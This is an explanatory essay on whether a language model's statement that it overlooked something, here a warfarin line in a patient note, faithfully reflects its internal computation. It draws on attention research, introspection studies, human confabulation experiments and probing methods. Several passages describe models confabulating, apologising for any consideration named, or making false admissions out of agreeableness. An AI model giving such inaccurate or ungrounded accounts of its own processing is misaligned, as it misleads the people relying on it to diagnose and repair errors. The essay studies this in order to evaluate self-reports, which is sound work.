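# When a language model says what it overlooked: what would make the statement faithful

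## What is a model claiming when it says it overlooked something?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use such models to read documents and recommend what to do. When a recommendation turns out badly, they often ask the model what went wrong, and it usually replies. A self-report is a sentence in which a model describes its own processing. A statement of neglect is a self-report that the model did not take a certain consideration into account, where a consideration is any fact, instruction or reason that bears on the answer.

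In an invented case, a doctor gives a model a patient note several thousand words long and asks whether the patient may take ibuprofen for a sore knee. One line reads "takes warfarin". Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. The model approves the ibuprofen. The doctor asks whether it missed anything, and the model replies that it did not take the warfarin into account.

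That reply can be a comment on the answer or on the process that produced it. As a comment on the answer, it means that the approval is wrong because it doesn't account for warfarin. This is easy to check, and anyone with the note and the approval could have written the same sentence, including an uninvolved second model. As a comment on the process, it makes the stronger claim that the line about warfarin played no part in how the model produced its approval. The doctor will probably understand it this way, and whether it is then true depends on what happened inside the network.

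### How the approval and the apology come about

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the parts of a transformer as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each token position has its own running vector in that stream, and each layer adds to it:

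vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and is often the part that retrieves facts learned in training. An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer and one position. A consideration is represented if the activations encode it in a form someone could read out.

Only the attention heads move information between positions. If "takes warfarin", far up in the note, is to affect the verdict at the end, some head has to carry that information there. From each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. At the position where the verdict is about to appear, the head compares the query with the key of every position so far. Each score is the dot product of query and key (a measure of how well they line up), divided by the square root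 of the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and writes a transformed version of the sum into the residual stream. For example, a head whose query matches the keys of drug names might put most of its weight on "warfarin" and copy mainly from the value vector at that position.

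After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many models write a chain of thought, which is working in ordinary language, before they answer. Each of its tokens becomes input for later tokens, so if the chain of thought mentions warfarin, the model can also use that mention when it produces the verdict.

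The model generates the apology in the same way. The doctor's question follows the note and the approval in the text, and the model generates a reply token by token. No separate mechanism inspects the earlier activations. Attention heads can still draw on the positions where the model computed the approval, so the reply could depend on what happened there. But they can equally draw on the line "takes warfarin" in the note, and that line and the approval are enough for the model to write the apology. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, a position paper on how to test self-reports, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues ask whether such reports reflect internal states with real causal effects or are "prompt-contingent narratives".

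### Where a consideration can drop out

Suppose hospital software trimmed the note to fit, and the warfarin line never reached the model. If the doctor asks "what about the warfarin?" and the model apologises for overlooking it, the model is describing an oversight that never happened.

A similar case can arise even when the note is complete. The danger comes from combining the two drugs, which the note does not spell out, so the model has to supply that fact from training. If the model registers the warfarin but does not retrieve the bleeding risk, "I overlooked the interaction" is true, while "I overlooked the warfarin" is true only loosely. If the model never learned the interaction in training, the omission is ignorance rather than oversight.

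The line may also reach the model and leave no usable trace. The token "warfarin" always has a vector at its own position, but the information that this patient takes a blood thinner may be missing from the positions where the model forms its verdict. In that case the model overlooked the line in the plainest sense, and its statement that it did so is true. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) recounts earlier findings that models retrieve facts from the middle of a long text less accurately than from its beginning or end, and that 18 leading models got worse well before their inputs reached the advertised maximum. These findings concern the models' answers, and a wrong answer does not show whether the model failed to represent the fact or represented it but did not use it.

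A model can represent a consideration without using it. It uses a consideration if that consideration has a causal effect on the answer, so that removing it would change the answer or its probability. A probe (a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from activations) might find "patient on a blood thinner" where the verdict forms, even though the model would have given the same approval without that information. "I overlooked it" could then mean either "I did not take the warfarin into account", which is true, or "I did not notice the warfarin", which is false.

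Now suppose the line did have an effect. It cut the probability of approval from 95% to 70%, but the model still approved, and its written answer covered dosage and taking the tablets with food. To the doctor this looks exactly like neglect, because the answer doesn't mention warfarin in either case. If the model then says it overlooked the line, that is a false admission, because it used the line.

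Or the model may have weighed the bleeding risk against the low dose, the short course and the patient's trouble with other painkillers, and decided in favour of approval, possibly without writing any of this out. That may be bad medicine, but the fault is in the model's judgement, so "I overlooked it" is false here too. It is also misleading, because it suggests that a reminder would have been enough. A hospital can repair the software that trims its notes, or move the drug list to the top of every page, but neither change helps with a model that registered the risk and discounted it.

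### Why attention weights do not settle it

The attention weight on "warfarin" does not show whether the model overlooked it. Attention weights have little in common with attention in the everyday sense, which is what we mean when we say that someone who overlooked something was "not paying attention". Normandale and colleagues draw on philosophers who describe everyday attention as a way of setting priorities over time, bringing some contents to the centre of a person's thinking and leaving others at the edge. An attention weight is one number, for one head and one pair of positions. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each has 1,024 separate weights running from the verdict's first token back to "warfarin", all of which can differ and none of which is the model's attention to the warfarin in the everyday sense.

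Researchers debated a simpler version of this in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. Their tasks ranged from rating film reviews to recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the output, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

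Neither expectation held up consistently. The rankings from attention weights and the deletion test agreed at about 0.3 for film reviews and about 0.4 for the diabetes notes, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights at random and, separately, searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one hostile review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", yet the prediction stayed the same. The diabetes notes were a partial exception. When a note did point to diabetes, moving the weights changed the prediction considerably, which Jain and Wallace attributed to a few telltale words. "Takes warfarin" is a similarly telltale phrase, so the exception may apply to it too.

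Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the weak agreement with other measures convincing but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the model that computes them. This gave them a lot of freedom, because an average film review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to keep the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

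They ran four tests of their own:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two news-sorting tasks this cost almost nothing, so those tasks could not tell anyone much about attention in either direction.
- They retrained the network from eight random starting points, to see how far weights drift when nobody is trying to move them. For notes without diabetes they drifted a lot.
- They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions with weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.
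- They handed each set of weights to a simpler network that looks at every word in isolation. On the diabetes task the original weights took it to an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.753, against 0.404 for equal weights and 0.503 for the second network's.

So the learned weights did contain real information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still warned against treating the weights as the only correct explanation of a decision, and the two papers are closer on that point than their titles suggest.

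In a transformer, a low attention weight on "warfarin" at the verdict may not mean that the model overlooked the word. An early layer may already have copied "on a blood thinner" to another position, such as the full stop at the end of the medication list, and when the model reaches the verdict it can use the copy without giving the word itself any weight. Jain and Wallace suspected something similar in their recurrent networks, where the state at each word may contain traces of every other word.

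A high attention weight is no better as evidence that the model used a token. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token in LLaMA and other widely used models often gets the maximum weight in 98% of heads, although it carries next to no information. Such a token is called an attention sink. Experiments in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that its value vector is unusually small, so a head that puts nearly all its weight there copies very little. A head's weights must add up to one, and the sink gives the head somewhere to put them. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that this keeps the network from blending information across positions too much.

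Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, turn the point into a formula. What a token contributes to a head's output is a product of three things:

contribution = attention weight × (length of value vector ÷ length of output vector) × cosine of the angle between them

The last factor can be negative, in which case the token pushes against the output that the head produces. The researchers tested the measure on four models of seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked tokens by contribution and by several rival scores, then removed tokens from the top or the bottom of each ranking. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Removing tokens from the bottom is the part of the test relevant to neglect, because it checks whether the tokens a score ranks as unimportant can be removed without loss. The contribution measure did best there too. But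 the result averages over many positions and mostly reflects how well the model predicts text in general, which is quite different from whether one line affected one verdict.

### Where the question stands now

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the use of attention weights to find out which inputs mattered, when other methods exist for that purpose. Later work has mostly given the weights a more limited role. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) count a passage as influencing the output if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. They confirm that averaging weights over all heads can be quite inaccurate, but some heads are informative. When a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head concentrated on the three distances in its answer, while two others favoured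 apparently unrelated text. They therefore learned a coefficient for each head from a set of removal experiments. The weighted combination predicted the effect of new removals about as well as methods that carry out many removals for every case. Attention weights can thus be good evidence of influence once someone has calibrated them against the measured effects of removal.

Without calibration, these methods do badly on a question very close to the warfarin one. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave five models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as a passage placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. The models sometimes answered from the passage and sometimes from memory, and the study tested whether the words highlighted by an explanation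 method showed which source a model had used. Highlights from an attention head in the last layer removed about 9% of the uncertainty. Choosing the head by how strongly it pushed towards one answer over the other removed about 17%, and deleting words one at a time removed about 20% in the typical case. Moreover, "answered from memory" covers both passages that the model failed to represent and passages that it weighed and rejected, and a model's statement that it overlooked something depends on the difference.

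Dangal and Shakya directly increased the attention that several small models gave to punctuation and function words such as "of" and "the", by 16 to 24%. Prediction did not improve in two models, seemed to get worse in a third, and showed mixed effects in a fourth that added up to roughly zero. They conclude that these tokens contribute through the content of their activations, not the amount of attention they receive. This only modestly supports a point that the other studies support more firmly, because they confirmed the increase only over short distances and function words are not drug names.

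### Why an absence is harder to check

Someone can show that the warfarin line affected the approval by finding a single head that carries the information to the verdict, blocking it, and seeing the probability of approval rise. Showing that the line had no effect requires ruling out every route, through any layer, head or intermediate position, and in whatever form the information might travel. Barez and colleagues make the general point that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Examining a model's internals helps, but they add that accounts of those internals are often incomplete and may identify one pathway while missing others that have the same function.

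*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, completes a sentence about "Aunt Sally" with the right name. To stop the model from producing the name, the researchers intervened on all the attention heads that did most to carry it forward, roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, another in a later layer takes over. When they froze the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. If they had blocked only one head and seen no change, the result would have wrongly suggested that the name on the earlier line did not matter. They also note that their method is better at explaining why a head attended to one position than why it didn't attend to the others, which still requires manual inspection.

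Redundancy in the text causes the same problem. Suppose the doctor deletes "takes warfarin", asks again, and gets the same approval. The model may have overlooked the line, or the note may mention a visit to the anticoagulation clinic two pages later, and the model may have taken the blood thinner into account both times.

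## What separates a faithful report from a confabulated one?

Suppose someone has ruled out every route by which the warfarin line could have affected the approval. The model's statement that it did not take the warfarin into account then accurately describes what happened inside the model. But this model may apologise for overlooking whatever a doctor brings up. If so, it would have written the same sentence even if the line had mattered a great deal, and the doctor learns nothing from it about how the approval came about.

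A faithful report is both accurate and grounded. A report is grounded if the internal state it describes causes it, so that the report would change if the state changed. A confabulated report lacks this grounding. It sounds sincere, but it is based on what is plausible rather than on the process it describes. Some confabulations happen to be true, so checking a report for accuracy will not always expose them.

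### The proposed standards

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for calling a model's description of its own state introspective, including accuracy and grounding. For instance, a model that describes itself as a transformer is accurate, but its description is not grounded, because it comes from training rather than from inspecting its own architecture.

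Lindsey also requires internality: the state must not influence the report through the model's own written output. If someone manipulates a model into repeatedly writing about one subject, it may report the repetition after a few sentences, but any reader of the text could do the same. In the warfarin case, a model fails this requirement if it rereads its approval, finds no mention of blood thinners, and infers that it must have overlooked them.

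Lindsey's last criterion is a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must internally represent a fact about its own state before or while it reports that fact. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation leads it to finish with "love". The report is accurate and depends on the stimulation, but the model may not have represented the fact that it had a thought about love. Lindsey therefore prefers questions that take a further step to answer, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts. The experiments use concept injection, which means adding the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asking what it notices. Lindsey found only indirect evidence for metacognitive representations in these experiments.

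The "love" shortcut depends on a concept that is active inside the model and influences the report, but an overlooked consideration may not be active at all. When the model says it overlooked something, the easy shortcut starts from the doctor's question, which contains the word "warfarin" and strongly suggests that something went wrong.

A stricter standard, drawn from research on human metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking), has two conditions. One is privileged access, which means the model has information about itself that an observer could not infer as well from its inputs and outputs. Passing a test does not establish privileged access if cues in the prompt are enough to pass it. The other is second-order computation, which means the model forms a representation of one of its own states. Merely reacting to a state is not enough, because every layer of a transformer reacts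 to the activations before it.

Suppose that tampering with a model makes some of its activation vectors unusually long, and that unusually long vectors make the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely. The model would then report tampering quite reliably without representing it, much as a bimetallic strip bends with the temperature without representing temperature. A model can also have privileged access without second-order computation. If asked how it would answer a question, it might work out the answer internally and report the result. Nobody has a direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

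Tests of grounding usually change the internal state and check whether the report changes with it. These tests are vulnerable to causal bypass, in which the intervention changes the report by a route that does not pass through the state the report is about. For example, fine-tuning a model on risky choices may make it risk-seeking and also teach it to say "I am risk-seeking". The model might then keep saying so even if it stopped being risk-seeking.

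The same thing could easily happen with warfarin. The doctor moves "takes warfarin" to the top of the note, in capitals, and asks again. The probability of approval falls, so the line now has an effect, and the model no longer says it overlooked the line. The report seems to have followed the internal state, but the model may instead have seen the capitals and inferred that nobody would miss such a line. To rule this out, researchers need an intervention that could plausibly produce the right report only by changing the internal state. Until they can change one state without disturbing others, they have to rely partly on intuition about what is plausible.

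Metacognitive representation and second-order computation matter for deciding whether a process counts as introspection, but the doctor does not need them to find out what went wrong with the approval. A mechanism as simple as the bimetallic strip would do, as long as it responded only to neglect.

### Accuracy and grounding for a statement of neglect

Accuracy depends on how much the line changed the probability of approval:

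effect = P(approval, with the line's influence) − P(approval, with that influence removed)

In the earlier example, where the line cut the probability from 95% to 70%, the effect is −25 percentage points. "I did not take the warfarin into account" is accurate only if the effect is close to zero. Grounding concerns a different probability, R, which is the probability that the model says it overlooked the warfarin. The whole requirement is then:

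|effect| ≤ ε, and R(no effect) − R(effect restored) is close to 1

Here ε is the largest effect that still counts as negligible, and someone has to choose it. The note, the written approval and the doctor's question must be the same in both cases. (If the model says "I did not notice the warfarin", the formula should ask whether the model represented the line instead of how much effect it had.)

Keeping the words the same makes the comparison hard to carry out. A given model that reads the same tokens computes the same activations, apart from rounding, so the two cases can't differ unless someone intervenes inside the network. For instance, a researcher might strengthen an attention head that could have carried "on a blood thinner" to the verdict. The model must also still approve the ibuprofen after the change, because otherwise it could tell the two cases apart from the text alone. If the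 probability of approval fell from 95% to 70%, the model would usually still approve.

The absence of an effect can cause a report, just as a working smoke alarm is silent because there is no smoke. An alarm with a flat battery is silent whether or not there is smoke. Similarly, a model might apologise by default for overlooking the warfarin, and hold back only when it finds a trace of the drug in the computation behind its verdict. Its apologies would be grounded, unlike those of a model that never checks.

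Three models could therefore give the doctor the same true statement. One apologises for anything the doctor names, and is right by luck. Another looks at the note and the approval, sees that the approval covers dosage and food but not warfarin, and is right by inference. The third has a grounded report. They come apart when the circumstances change:

| How the model arrives at its report | No effect, approval silent on warfarin | Effect restored, same words | No effect, but a remark about warfarin follows the verdict |
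|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises for anything | "Overlooked it" (true) | "Overlooked it" (false) | "Overlooked it" (true) |
| Infers from the text | "Overlooked it" (true) | "Overlooked it" (false) | "Took it into account" (false) |
| Grounded report | "Overlooked it" (true) | "Took it into account" (true) | "Overlooked it" (true) |

In the last column, the model that reasons about the text does worse than the one that apologises for everything, because it takes the remark about warfarin at face value. That remark was added after the verdict and did not affect it.

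### What people say about their own choices

Psychologists have found this problem in people too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had played a part. This is a false denial, a statement that a consideration played no part when it did.

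In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the rate of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when they explained their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

People also cited influences that had no detectable effect. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions included a description of the baby's filthy crib. The description did not change the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the extract more powerful. A power saw running in the corridor did not affect how students rated a film, but 55% of those who heard it believed it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

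Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked what influenced them answer by judging which causes are plausible, so they are right when the plausible cause was the real one. In one experiment, women read a job applicant's file, rated the applicant, and said what had influenced their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual influences. Observers who had never seen the file and worked from one-line descriptions of the same factors reached 0.98. For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the women's reports correlated at −0.31, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which is very close to the condition of privileged access.

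Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their work. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look silly, and the hidden influence may not have been the main cause of a choice. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) has argued that sceptics misread the stocking study, because people introspect on the process of deciding and not on the psychological causes behind it. That may vindicate a shopper who says "I compared the knit", but it helps less with a statement about what someone overlooked, which is a claim about causes.

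It is also possible to explain something that never happened. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* describes experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, were given the other one by sleight of hand, and explained why they had preferred it. A model is in a similar position when it apologises for overlooking a line that the hospital's software had already trimmed from its input.

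In other circumstances people do much better. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which differed in nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The reported and estimated weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices. In the studies of homes, about half had relied on a single attribute, and most of these could say which one, in effect reporting correctly that the other eight had played no part.

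This is the closest human counterpart to a true statement that something was overlooked, and it counts against the view that people have little insight into their own decisions. But the conditions made accurate reports easier. Participants had all nine attributes in front of them and made the same kind of choice a hundred times, whereas the doctor is asking about one approval and one line in a long note.

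### What "I did not notice" leaves open

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to count the passes in a video of a basketball game while a person in a gorilla suit, or a woman with an umbrella, walked through the players. Participants missed the intruder 46% of the time, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. Simons and Chabris used "notice" to mean consciously experience, and they pointed out that an unnoticed object may still influence people's later decisions. So even when a person reports not noticing something, the report does not show that it had no effect on them.

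A person who reports noticing nothing unusual may still have seen something. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with more than 25,000 participants. In one, people compared the arms of a cross that appeared for a fifth of a second, and on the last trial a red line appeared as well. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told everyone that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger version, even people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

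That figure could arise if about 27% of these people knew which side the line was on and the rest guessed, or if many of them had faint information, so it does not mean that most of them secretly saw the line. Each person did only one critical trial, so the result describes the group. In the experiments with moving shapes, the non-noticers did slightly better than chance on colour and shape, but not on side.

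Nartker and colleagues explain the denials with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. They showed some participants no extra object and asked them the same question. In the last experiment, 71% of people said yes when there had been an object (the hit rate, H) and about 7% said yes when there had not (the false alarm rate, FA). The function z converts each rate into a distance on a bell curve:

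sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA) = 2.01

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)] = 0.45

A criterion of zero means that people favour neither answer, and a positive criterion means that they lean towards no. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, about 84% would have said yes when there was an object, and 16% when there was not. The share of people who "missed" the object would have fallen from 29% to 16%, even though nobody saw any better. So "I did not notice" partly reflects how much evidence people require before they say yes. They may require a lot because they are unsure that what they saw was unusual, or because noticing it might suggest that they neglected the task.

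A language model's threshold may well lean the other way. Because the doctor's question invites an admission, a model that has learned to be agreeable may admit to an oversight on very little evidence. How often it says "I overlooked it" is therefore uninformative unless we also know how often it says so when the consideration did affect the answer. Suppose it admits to an oversight in 90% of the cases where the line had no effect and in 85% of the cases where it had one. Its sensitivity is then about 0.25, which means it can hardly tell the two kinds of case apart. The difference between the two values of R in the formula for grounding also measures this ability, since a general readiness to apologise raises both values.

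### Is a good inference enough?

Some philosophers would say that grounding is too strict a requirement. Peter Carruthers, for example, argues that people know their own judgements and decisions largely by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. If human self-knowledge is mostly inference, it seems unfair to dismiss a model's reports for being inferred, as long as they're usually right.

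The inference from the note and the text is good enough if the doctor only wants to know whether to withdraw the approval, but not if the doctor wants to know what to repair. Imagine 100 such approvals. In 90 of them the line had no effect, and in the other ten the model weighed the bleeding risk and discounted it. A model that infers "I must have overlooked it" every time is right in 90 cases, but the doctor could make the same guess just as accurately without asking. In the ten cases it gets wrong, moving the drug list to the top of the page will not help.

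An inference can also rest on better evidence. The model could run the question many times with and without the warfarin line and report the difference in how often it approves. This would violate Lindsey's internality criterion, because the model would be reading its own outputs. It also wouldn't be privileged access, because anyone with a copy of the model could do the same. But the report would change if the line's effect changed, so the doctor would have better reason to trust it than a fluent apology. An inferred report is weak when its evidence would look the same whether or not the model had neglected the line.

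General knowledge about oneself is most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has read about cognitive biases may say, correctly, that they judged a risk by how easily examples came to mind, because people generally do. They might say the same even when they had looked up the figures. A model may have learned that models tend to miss facts in the middle of long texts, and may cite this whenever a doctor points to such a fact. That works as long as the tendency holds. If a hospital introduces a new format for its notes, the model may stop missing those lines but still say it missed them. Training cannot supply a correct generalisation for every format in advance.

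A grounded report depends on what happened in the case at hand, so it could remain accurate where the generalisations fail. But the mechanism that connects the model's internal state to its report is also a product of training, and a new format might disrupt it too. A model whose reports follow its internal state on familiar notes would still have to pass the same test on unfamiliar ones.

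## How can one tell whether a consideration was represented inside the model?

"I did not notice the warfarin" is a claim about what the model represented, and researchers usually check such a claim by training a probe on the model's activations.

### Building a probe for the warfarin line

A researcher would start with labelled prompts, say 2,000 patient notes, each followed by the question about ibuprofen. Half the notes contain "takes warfarin", and the other half replace "warfarin" with a drug that does not thin the blood. The researcher would then run every prompt through the model and save one activation from each run, such as the layer 20 vector at the last position before the verdict. If that vector has 4,096 entries, each note yields a labelled list of 4,096 numbers.

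The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a probability:

P(blood thinner) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each of its entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that the probability is high for the warfarin notes and low for the others. The language model does not change. Researchers call this a linear probe because it only adds up weighted entries.

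The researcher fits the probe on 1,600 of the notes and tests it on the other 400. This separate test is essential because a probe with more weights than training notes can usually match any set of labels, even random ones. On the held-out notes, a probe that has learned nothing useful scores about 50%. A score of 95% means the information is present at that layer and position, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The researcher can then apply the probe to the activation from the doctor's conversation.

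What the probe learns depends on the notes used to train it. If the patients on warfarin also tend to have an irregular heartbeat, the probe may be detecting the heart condition instead. The notes should also include patients who stopped taking warfarin years ago, or whose mother takes it. Otherwise the probe may only detect that the word "warfarin" appears somewhere in the note.

Where a probe is applied also matters. Almost any probe will succeed at the word "warfarin" itself, but that success reveals little about the verdict. A model with 32 layers reading a note of 4,000 tokens has 128,000 places to probe, and a probe in the wrong one can make information seem absent. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, had two models reason through simple mazes and trained probes to predict which of four directions a model would choose if it had to stop reasoning at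 that point. In one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same linear probe scored 65.5% at random positions and 75.1% at positions the researchers had selected as promising. Guessing would score 25%.

### When a probe succeeds on information the model does not use

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in its own training, rather than because the model represented the consideration. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking this with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary. In the warfarin case, the researcher would randomly assign every drug name to group A or group B and train the same kind of probe to recover the group. The model cannot have represented these groups, so a probe that recovers them has memorised which drug goes where. Only the amount by which the warfarin probe outperforms this control is evidence that the model represented the consideration.

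Even a probe that passes may detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested for this with a method called amnesic probing. They trained a probe, deleted the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the information. Then they checked whether the model's predictions had changed. How easily a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property affected the predictions. Dimofte and colleagues accordingly treat probe accuracy as a measure of what a probe can decode, and make no causal claims from it.

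A probe can also recover a property that makes up very little of an activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts activations from known properties of the input, the reverse of what a probe does. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still recover speech sounds from the top layers with reasonable accuracy, but those sounds accounted for a negligible fraction of the variation in the activations. The model might nonetheless use them, since a small component can have large effects.

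### When a probe fails on information the model has

A linear probe can miss information that is present in an activation, because it relies on a weighted sum of the activation's entries. For example, two entries might have the same sign when the patient takes a blood thinner and opposite signs when the patient does not. No weighted sum of the two entries separates these groups, but their product does, since it is positive only when the patient takes a blood thinner.

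Non-linear probes can be more accurate than linear ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. In the maze experiments, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised accuracy in the second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.3% to 62.1%. But a more flexible probe can also more easily learn the task itself, so the control task is even more important. Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to prefer.

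A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence for "I did not notice the warfarin." The evidence is stronger if several kinds of probe fail across many layers and positions, and if the same probes succeed on notes where the model does warn about the interaction. All of them could still miss information that the model represents in an unfamiliar format.

### A trace the model could not report

A probe can also find information that a model fails to report when asked. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, using OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published its weights from every stage of training. Each prompt contained nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." The researchers added the same vector to the activations of every word in one sentence, without changing the text, and asked the model which sentence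 had been altered. In the main setting, they added the vector at the earliest layer and made it four times as long as a typical activation.

The model's answer was taken to be the digit from 1 to 9 to which it assigned the highest probability, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. A nine-way logistic regression probe was trained to identify the sentence the model was asked to identify, using the layer 24 activation at the position where the model was about to answer. Each probe was trained on 288 labelled trials and tested on held-out passages.

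| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, then, a probe could read the location of the change almost perfectly at the position where the model answered, but the model's own answers were no better than guesses. Ferrara, whom the paper cites, likewise found that probes could recover information about an intervention when models' verbal reports were unreliable. If a probe detects the warfarin at the position where the model gives its verdict, and the model says it noticed nothing, that doesn't show the model is hiding something, because it may be unable to put the information into words.

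The comparison slightly favours the probe, because only the probe had labelled examples. At such an early stage, the model may not have learned to answer questions of this kind. The gap also depended on the setting, which Rubin and colleagues chose after looking at a wider range of results. When they altered the sentence at layer 6 of the released model, the probe reached 83.1% and the model 37.7%.

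Their most useful result for judging a claim of neglect comes from untrained networks. In these, the probe located the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A separate experiment used three networks with random weights, no question in the prompt, and an added vector eight times the typical length. A probe placed just after the list was right 31.5% of the time, and one placed 256 tokens later was right 21.5% of the time. Without the added vector, both figures were about 11%.

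The attention heads of an untrained network carry traces of earlier tokens forward because of how a transformer is built, even though the network has not noticed anything in the everyday sense. So a warfarin probe that does slightly better than chance at the verdict shows very little, and it would be better to compare it with the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. However, these traces came from very large disturbances. With a vector of ordinary length, the probe in the random networks scored 12.2%, barely more than with no vector, so a single line in a patient note might leave nothing readable in an untrained network.

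The same study shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. Probes trained on the random networks transferred to new numbered sentences, with accuracies of 20.6 to 28.9%, but fell to about chance when the researchers removed the numbering. Removing it also shortened the text and shifted every position, and the researchers do not take the failure as evidence that the information was gone.

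### Reading what the model is ready to say

A probe tests for something a researcher has chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and applied it mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

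The method starts by nudging an activation slightly and measuring how the vectors in the final layer move, at the same position and at later ones. A table of these effects, with a row for each entry of the final vector and a column for each entry of the earlier one, is a Jacobian matrix. The researchers average it over a thousand pieces of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and positions, with t′ at or after t

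Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The averaging is needed because the effect in any one text depends on what that text is about. In a conversation about ibuprofen, strengthening the idea of warfarin might mainly make the model say "no". Across a thousand unrelated texts such effects tend to cancel out, leaving the general tendency to say "warfarin". The readout for a given activation is then:

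lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

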